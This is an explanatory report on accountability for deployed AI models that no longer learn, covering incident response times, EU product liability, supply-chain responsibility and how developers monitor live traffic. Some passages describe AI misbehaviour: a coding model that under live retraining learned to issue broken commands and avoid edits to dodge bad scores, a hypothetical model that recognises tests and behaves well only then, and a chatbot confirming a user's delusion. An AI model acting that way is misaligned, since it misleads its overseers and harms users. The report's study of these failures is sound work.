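# Accountability for deployed AI models that no longer receive training feedback

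## What changes when a deployed model stops receiving training feedback?

Accountability for deployed AI models concerns how people find, correct and answer for an AI system's failures once the public is using it. It is a separate subject from training because most AI models stop learning when they are released. During training, a bad output gets a low score that is used to adjust the model, but after release a bad output doesn't change the model. If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice on Monday, it is just as likely to give that advice on Tuesday to anyone who asks in the same way, unless a person has noticed and intervened.

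### Weights, scores and release

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar products, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how probable each possible output is for a given input. Training sets the weights. Much of training consists of predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights based on the grade. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its coding model this way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

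In the simplest form of the method, the adjustment to each weight is a product:

change in weight = step size × score × slope

The slope here is how quickly the logarithm of the output's probability rises as that weight rises. A positive score makes the output more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. Training feedback is a score or correction that someone uses to update the weights in this way. A user's click on a thumbs-down button becomes training feedback only if the developer (the company that trains the model) uses it in an update.

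At release, the developer saves one version of the weights, called a snapshot, and runs many copies of it for customers. The developer no longer updates the weights, so nothing users do changes them. Every copy has the same weights and therefore the same faults. Because outputs are partly random, a fault usually appears only some of the time, for example in one of every thousand answers to a certain type of question. If nothing else changes, that rate stays the same after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake after its user has corrected it a hundred times. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe the same problem in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks: an agent that resolves a difficult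 customer request today starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow.

Tablan and colleagues list several reasons developers stop training a model after release: the cost of training infrastructure, the need to repeat evaluation and safety testing for every update, and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what the model could do before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models forget more, and describes two partial remedies: mixing old material in with the new, and adding a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out two further obstacles: a developer's training servers typically cannot reach the environments where customers run the model, and the signals from those environments are unstructured text with no score attached. It proposes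 extracting lessons from the model's own sessions, training them into the weights and redeploying the model, but this approach is still at the research stage. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged that computer scientists had not yet made learning after release robust enough for large language models.

### What can still change around the weights

A product with fixed weights can still behave differently from one week to the next. The operator can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, without any training. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The operator can also change the filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. The tools a model may use and the permissions of its users can change too.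 In May 2026, OpenAI withdrew canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from two GPT-5.5 models, and in July it opened GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paid plans only.

An episode in the same notes shows the difference between changing the system around a model and changing the model itself. During 2025, OpenAI used a router, a program that decides which model answers, to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. This did not change any model's weights. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant with new weights, trained to handle such conversations itself.

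The October version still carried the name GPT-5 Instant, so a product name may cover several fixed models in turn. Anthropic has a stricter rule for the identifiers that programmers use for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to one snapshot for as long as it exists, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Even so, Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. OpenAI also offers names that act as pointers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to the model "gpt-5.6-sol". The name on the screen may therefore not be enough for someone investigating a failure, who needs to know the snapshot and the surrounding settings at the time.

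Memory is a newer layer, in which a developer or customer attaches a store of written notes that the model searches while it works, so that the system learns without any change to its weights. Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells such a store, tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks, each run four times. With the open-weight model Mistral Large, notes based only on whether each attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policies but kept no notes. Notes based on the correct solution, supplied after a failure, raised it to 2.6 times. The feedback was always right and the same tasks were repeated, so ordinary use would probably yield less. Bad notes are at least easy to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an operator can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, whereas nobody knows how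 to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### Products that retrain on live use

A few products do keep updating their models' weights after deployment. The 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained Composer on its users' reactions. In each cycle, which took about five hours, the company collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, turned users' responses into scores, computed new weights, ran tests to catch anything that had got worse, and deployed the result. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step, which it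 called fast for the industry.

Each of these versions was still a fixed model during its short time in service. The training loop corrected only what the score measured, and it sometimes made the model's behaviour worse. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Training then pushed the model towards broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts avoided a bad score. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues spotted the drop in edits through monitoring and rewrote the scoring rule. Even with this feedback, people had to notice a fault that training was making worse. The loop would presumably miss a security hole that a user discovers six months later, because Composer received its feedback within an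 hour of suggesting an edit.

It is unclear how far Cursor still works this way. Its newest model is a separate release trained jointly with SpaceXAI, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions no retraining on live use.

### Four times and a formula

For everything else, the damage from a fault depends heavily on how long it lasts. Four measurements describe the response, all counted from the moment the failure begins:

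- Detection time runs until the developer knows of the failure.
- Containment time runs until the developer stops or limits the harm, perhaps by switching off a feature, even if the cause remains.
- Repair time runs until the developer removes the cause.
- Disclosure time runs until the developer tells the people affected, or the public.

Measuring response time from the first complaint would make the developer look better than it should, because a company that acts within hours of learning about a fault may still have let it continue for months.

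One small, mostly harmless case began on 10 January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at some settings and mistakenly lowered the Extended setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February and explained the error in its release notes the same day, so containment, repair and disclosure each took 25 days. The notes give no date for detection, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed for most of that period, or staff may have known about it for a while. A developer can also contain a problem before repairing it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitors had detected a rise in flagged content. This contained the problem, but repairing it would have required a version with the intended improvement and without the fault.

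Containment time enters directly into a simple estimate of harm:

expected harmful outputs = conversations per day × failure rate × days until containment

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and a fault produces a harmful output once in a million conversations, the expected number of harmful outputs is 10 a day. Containing the fault in one day instead of 30 reduces the expected total from 300 to 10.

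Suppose that 29 of those 30 days pass before anyone at the company knows about the problem. Halving the remaining day of work would prevent 5 harmful outputs, while halving the detection time would prevent 145. An incomplete measure can also prevent many harmful outputs if it comes early. If a filter stops nine in ten of them from the end of the first day, the total falls from 300 to 39, with 10 on the first day and 29 over the following 29 days.

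The formula gives an average that assumes steady traffic and a steady failure rate, but real failures cluster. A fault that depends on one topic may cause no bad answers for weeks and then hundreds on the day the topic is in the news. The formula also leaves out severity, so it counts 300 rude replies the same as 300 wrong drug doses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an unsolved question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so a register could record the same 300 outputs as a single entry or as 300.

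### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing before deployment lowers the failure rate, but rare faults are hard to detect in a test of any practical size. If one conversation in a million fails, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. The developer needs about 3 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The service in the example handles that many in a little over seven hours.

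That calculation is also valid only if the test conversations resemble real ones, which is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives more reasons to expect surprises. Risk assessment methods are immature, and the range of possible uses is enormous. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems, or when malicious users think of new ways to misuse it. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Some harms take time to develop.

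A model can become more dangerous after it has passed its tests, because people find new tools and methods that get more out of the same weights. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. The change makes self-directing agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from journalists. Memory can also change how a model behaves after testing. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that current evaluation treats AI systems as fixed at release and so ignores how their behaviour develops with experience.

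Testing is still worthwhile, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that good safety engineering prioritizes designing out hazards over responding to accidents. In the formula, testing reduces the failure rate and a good response reduces the number of days. Reducing the number of days still matters because no developer can get the failure rate to zero.

### The sequence that replaces the update

In training, the same software receives a score and changes the weights. After release, people and organisations have to do the equivalent work in seven steps, each dependent on the ones before it.

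1. Notice. Somebody, or some monitoring program, has to recognise an output as harmful. Automated monitors miss a good deal: Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. Record. Noticing tells staff which conversation to preserve. They can preserve it only if the system was already storing what the model received, produced and did.
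3. Report. The record has to reach someone with the authority to act, and it has to be specific enough (which snapshot, what input, what time) for that person to take it seriously.
4. Investigate. Investigators use the report and the record to reproduce the failure and to work out whether the cause lies in the weights, the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the way somebody used the product.
5. Contain. The investigation shows, at least roughly, which part to restrict. The options run from blocking one user to withdrawing the model, though a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.
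6. Repair. Containment buys time for a proper correction, which needs the cause as well as the symptom. If the cause is in the weights, the developer has to turn the failure into new training feedback and release another snapshot.
7. Answer for it. Someone explains what happened, who knew and when, and what they did, to people entitled to ask and to impose consequences. That takes the records from all six earlier steps.

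In practice the order is looser. A company facing a serious failure should contain it on a rough diagnosis and investigate properly afterwards. The process that O'Brien and colleagues borrow from cybersecurity follows this pattern, moving from preparation to monitoring, then to executing the restriction, and finally to recovery and follow-up. But a missing step still tends to stop the later ones from working. If each of the seven steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, fewer than half of all failures would make it through all seven. The true figures are unknown and surely vary from step to step. The last step has no counterpart in training, where a bad score changes the weights without anyone having to give an explanation.

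## Who answers for a deployed model, and to whom?

Answering for a failure, the last of the seven steps, requires another party with the standing to ask for an explanation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. If the judgment is unfavorable, the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits companies with little alteration.

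Bovens's definition of accountability is narrow. A developer that publishes a list of its model's known faults is being transparent, but it is not yet accountable under this definition, because no particular reader can demand a better explanation or impose consequences for a poor one. The consequences can be formal, such as fines and damages, or informal, such as bad publicity. An ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may still be effective if a parliament acts on the findings.

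Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. A company whose chatbot injures someone could face a court, a regulator and a group of angry parents at once. Each would apply different standards, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

### Why the model cannot be the actor

If a user asks a language model why it gave a bad answer, it will produce a fluent explanation, which can seem to meet part of this definition. But the explanation is another output from the same weights, and the model usually has no record of the conversation when a new one starts.

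Imposing consequences is the bigger difficulty. Bovens points out that officials who expect a bad verdict often change their conduct in advance, which is much of the reason for having forums. Reprimanding a fixed model may change its behavior for the rest of that conversation, but not in conversations with other users. The developer can withdraw the model or train a successor on the failure. People at the company make those decisions, and a forum can question them about any delay.

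In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

If the actor has to be a company or a person, a forum still has to choose which one to hold accountable. Bovens describes four options: the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member of it, or each individual according to what he or she did. Courts often choose the organisation because this saves them from working out which employee did what. Individual accountability is fairer but requires good records of who decided what. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to create some of those records in advance. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*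 (2026), developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the assignment in their safety frameworks.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

That code deals with the people inside one company, but most AI products involve several. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this changes the problem. One firm trains a model, another rents it through an API (a connection that lets one company's software call another's) and builds a product on it, and a third may supply the servers. Each depends on the others, and typically none controls the whole chain.

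A company in an AI supply chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The developer doesn't know all the ways customers use its model, and the customers don't know how the developer trained and tested it. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases nobody can carry one out.

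Bargaining power is also uneven, since a large developer hardly depends on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the developer for its main product. Cobbe and colleagues observe that developers use this position to write standard contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their service and reserve the right to change or withdraw it at will. They want accountability to follow actual control, but offer no concrete scheme for achieving it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. These criteria are sensible, but they can easily point to different companies. There is also little data to apply them to, since researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

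### A shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose an online shop that sells cleaning products rents a model from a developer. The shop writes a system prompt, connects the model to its product catalogue and offers the chatbot under its own name inside a messaging app. A customer asks whether two products are safe to mix. The chatbot answers yes, and the customer mixes them, inhales a toxic gas and ends up in hospital.

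| Party | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, its own filters, which snapshots remain available | Who the customer is and what happened after the answer |
| Deployer (the shop) | The system prompt, the catalogue, whether the chatbot stays on | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Platform (the messaging app) | Whether the chatbot's account stays open | The shop's instructions and the model's workings |
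| User (the customer) | The question, and whether to follow the advice | Almost everything behind the screen |

Several parties may hold the relevant records. The shop may have the conversation, if its software saved it, along with the system prompt and the catalogue entries the model looked up. The developer received the same text through its API and may still have a copy, depending on its contract and retention settings. Only the developer can say for certain which snapshot and filters were running. The messaging app has the messages, and the customer may have only a screenshot.

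The shop can protect its own customers within minutes by switching the chatbot off or adding a warning to the system prompt. But if the fault is in the weights, every other business that rents the model still has it, and only the developer can fix it. The developer may not hear about the accident unless the shop reports it.

If the shop used its system prompt to tell the model to reassure customers that all its products work well together, the developer has a good defence. If the model gives the same answer without a system prompt, the shop has a good complaint against the developer. Each company therefore has a reason to look for the cause of the problem in the other's part of the system.

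### What identifiable companies have done in practice

The best available evidence on whether anyone answers in such cases is *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the AI Incident Database. This public database collects alleged AI harms and near misses, mainly from news reports, and as of March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The researchers sorted every incident by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read the material on the 48 incidents with at least one report that the database's editors had tagged as a "response", and compared similar incidents that did and did not receive one.

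The editors had meant the tag for official statements by developers or deployers, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were official, proactive statements. The rest recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that a journalist or regulator extracted from the company. Several of the company remarks blamed somebody else. For example, when a sepsis-prediction system performed worse in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

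Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not lead to more accountability. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. This means that about 16 of roughly 430 incidents involving a single developer-deployer had a response, compared with about 14 of roughly 90 in which neither party was known.

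That comparison is weaker than it looks. If nobody knows who built or used a system, a tagged response cannot have come from the responsible party. Most of these incidents were deepfakes, and the tags recorded parents, schools and lawmakers demanding action. So the figures show which incidents drew public protest, not which ones companies answered. The database also relies heavily on English-language news and a few prolific contributors. The count of five official statements is better evidence for the conclusion, although the editors began tagging only in 2023 and may have missed some.

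The more detailed comparisons by Richards and colleagues are suggestive. Of the incidents that drew a response, seven harmed users and involved one organisation as both developer and deployer. In three of these, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as a statement or a temporary suspension of a feature. Where other businesses had deployed the language models, as the shop did, the researchers found no response from the large technology companies that had built them.

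### What the EU's new liability law changes

A court is the forum most likely to make both companies answer to the injured customer. In the EU, the main instrument will be the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024). It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so the customer has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, now counts as a product.

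The customer could probably sue both companies. A business that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component is also liable. The customer may claim the full sum from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the other. No contract can limit the customer's rights, so the developer's disclaimers would affect only its dispute with the shop. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the shop's design or instructions. The Directive does not cover services as such, so the shop might argue that its chatbot was part of a retail service.

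Customers can now prove a defect more easily. Once the customer has made a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant records, and it must presume a defect if they don't. Either company may rebut that presumption. In the explanatory recitals that open the same law, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the European Parliament and Council add that the presumption also applies to a product without the logging that other laws require.

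The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under it. The first published text of the new Directive read "after 9 December", so neither law would have covered products launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this to "after 8 December". National parliaments also have to pass the rules into their own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post for small businesses, that Germany did so in October, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

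A snapshot released in November 2026 therefore seems to stay under the old rules for as long as it is in use. A later update brings the product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that makes the product more dangerous. The courts will have to decide whether an ordinary new snapshot meets that test.

### Control after sale and missing updates

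Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if a defect arose after the product left their hands, but the new Directive restricts it. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and during that time it remains liable for defects that come from its software or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety".

For a fixed model, the rule on updates matters when a danger appears after release, for example when somebody publishes a new way around the model's safeguards and the developer does nothing for six months. It matters less when the bad advice comes from the weights, because the fault was there on the day of release and the old defence would have failed anyway. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity, so it is uncertain how far a court would extend the rule to harmful advice. They also state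 that the Directive imposes no duty to supply updates, but that other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life. Under the Directive alone, a developer can leave a known fault in place but risks having to pay for any injuries that result.

A manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the recitals, this test covers the whole period of the manufacturer's control, and the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer's own staff knew. Once user reports had revealed a defect, a developer probably couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't known about the defect at launch.

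The Directive leaves large gaps. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover pure financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so the Air Canada customer would get nothing under it. It also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the shop had built its chatbot on such a model, the shop alone would answer for it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. The Parliament's centrist parties are split on the question, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

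### Can advice be a defective product?

Courts in the US and the EU have refused to treat bad advice in print as a defective product. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected product liability claims by two readers who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and become seriously ill. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled the same way on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new Directive counts software as a product but still excludes information.

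A chatbot's answer is arguably both. The customer in the example could describe the failure as wrong information about chemicals or as software without a working safeguard against dangerous questions, and the second description is much more likely to succeed. A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. She allowed product liability claims to go ahead only where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. This early trial court ruling does not bind other courts, so the question remains open in American law.

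### Does liability speed up repair?

The economic argument for liability is that it makes delay cost the company money. In the earlier example, a fault produces 10 harmful outputs a day. If one in a hundred injures someone who wins €50,000 in damages, each day until containment costs the company €5,000 on average. Spending €100,000 to contain the fault 20 days sooner would then break even.

The incentive weakens quickly if victims don't sue. If only one in ten traces the injury to the chatbot, a day's delay costs €500, and the same spending would have to shorten the delay by 200 days to break even. Liability works best for harms that are sudden and easy to attribute, like the gas in the example, and worst for slow ones with many possible causes.

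The usual objection to liability is that it makes companies secretive. An honest public account of a failure helps other developers, but it also helps a claimant's lawyer, so a cautious company may publish less, investigate less or avoid putting its findings in writing. The five official statements that Richards and colleagues found contained almost no technical detail. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that nobody with any power had asked for more.

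Product liability rules protect fixes better than explanations of what went wrong. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective. Under the EU Directive, an update does not by itself show that the previous version was defective, and a recall creates no presumption of a defect, although a court may take the recall into account. A developer can therefore release a corrected snapshot at fairly low legal risk, but these rules do not protect a frank report on what was wrong with the old one. No-fault liability makes such a report slightly less risky, because a claimant who need not prove carelessness gains less from an admission that staff knew about the problem. Admitting that the product was unsafe is still damaging, and that is the information other developers most need. Some reporting schemes offer legal protection in return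 for candid reports.

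## How do developers find out that a deployed model has failed?

Developers find some failures through their own monitoring. For the rest, they depend on users, outside researchers, journalists and claimants' lawyers, who often find failures late but can see harms that the developer's servers don't record.

### Automatic checks on live traffic

Developers typically check conversations in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "allowed") screen inputs and outputs while the user waits. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine what the fast ones flag. Other monitors go through stored logs at intervals, looking for problems a live check could not recognise.

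A live classifier can screen every message, but it mostly finds the kinds of harm it was built to find. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. Across groups of similar conversations, the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The results are two years old, and the researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so the results are better evidence of the types of error than of today's error rates.

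Checks on single messages also miss dangers that build up slowly. OpenAI describes signs of self-harm that become clear only over time, because they are scattered through an otherwise ordinary conversation.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the service in the earlier example, with 10 million conversations and 10 harmful outputs a day, uses a classifier that catches all 10 but also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. Staff would receive about 10,010 alerts a day, 10 of them for harmful outputs. A less sensitive classifier would produce fewer alerts but would probably miss some of the 10.

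The most detailed evidence of how well monitoring works inside a company comes from Microsoft's internal records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents there from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Of the AI incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from older services, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so both gaps may have narrowed since.

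Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail involved bad output, and the rest were slow services or failed deployments. Users often found the bad output, so the 38.3% of incidents reported by people probably understates how much developers rely on people to notice a bad answer. That reliance slows repairs, because engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors reported them. Unlike a customer's complaint, a monitor's alert often names the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide.

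### Why rare failures escape sampling

A developer that doesn't know what to look for can have reviewers read a random sample of stored conversations. Rare failures escape such a sample for the same reason that they escape testing before release. If a fraction p of all conversations contains the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Reviewers who read a new sample of 10,000 each day would need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then about 3,000 would have occurred.

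Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many conversations. They can also easily dismiss a single strange answer as a fluke, and they would need about 63 days to have a 95% chance of seeing three examples.

More common problems do appear in samples, but they are hard to measure. Platformer reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people when the service had 800 million users. This is a rate of distress among users, not of failures by the model. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven such people. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would flag about ten others, so most of the people it flagged would be false positives.

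### Summaries of stored conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio lets analysts study stored conversations without having to read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts browse the groups on a map-like display and investigate anything suspicious. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category.

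Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Tamkin and colleagues report that it found a large group of near-identical requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts belonged to an automated network, which Anthropic banned.

Clio is fairly cheap to run. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so covering all 10 million in the example would cost about $4,900 a day. But the way it groups conversations can hide rare failures. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few accounts to protect privacy. Anthropic drops that rule for safety work, but Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A failure that happened three times in a million conversations would most likely be placed in a larger group with a harmless title.

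Anthropic excludes some customers from these analyses, including trusted organisations whose contracts require zero data retention. If the online shop in the earlier example had such a contract, the developer could not find the dangerous advice this way.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for a harm that classifiers for banned content would miss. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations from a sample of 1.5 million held on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025, and a larger model rated the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about being followed. These ratings measure risk, and the researchers usually couldn't tell what the user did next. However, 0.048% of conversations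 contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. The researchers think this is an underestimate, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

A company can also search its stored conversations again once it knows what to look for, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### What users notice

Users can report a fault that nobody thought to test for, but the developer has to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company struggled to do this in August and September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse, although the model's weights had not changed.

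| Fault | What users could notice | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug affecting the choice of words | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |

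The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic started investigating only late in the month, so detection took most of the 30 days. The company said it could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation. A rough calculation shows this is plausible. Suppose users complain about 5% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, which nobody would notice. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it reaches 5.8%.

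Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks missed the faults:

- Its tests were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores barely moved.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.
- The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
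- When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's traffic change.

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug by accident. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status notices, described two of the faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, is unusually detailed for the industry and says that users' specific reports helped isolate the causes.

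Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Claude Code had a similar decline in quality in spring 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. One made the model reason less by default, one contained a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and one told it to be brief. Staff began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion bug. Anthropic reversed the last change on 20 April and published its explanation three days later. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. These faults were in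 the product built around the model, not in the servers that run it, so the 2025 remedies might not have caught them even if they worked as intended.

Users were unhappy in both episodes, but complaints reveal much less when a harmful answer pleases the person who gets it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A developer that relied on ratings would conclude that those conversations had gone well. Complaint forms also do little for people harmed by somebody else's use of a model. The target of a deepfake, for example, may not know which company's model produced it.

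Even a user who recognises a problem has little reason to report it. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya's report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed developers' practices. It found that most developers offered feedback forms or email addresses, but few rewarded feedback or disclosed what they did with it.

### Researchers, journalists and courts

Outside researchers can test a model, for example by asking the same dangerous question in fifty different ways. This can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. But the researchers can't see the developer's logs, so they can't tell how often real users run into the fault. Some companies encourage this testing with bug bounties, which are payments for reporting a specific flaw.

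Bounties and reporting channels work best for conventional security holes, for which software companies have long had an agreed procedure. The procedure is less clear when a model behaves badly without a security breach. The US standards institute NIST held workshops on monitoring in 2025 with about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records participants' confusion over where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security vulnerability, and complaints that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage.

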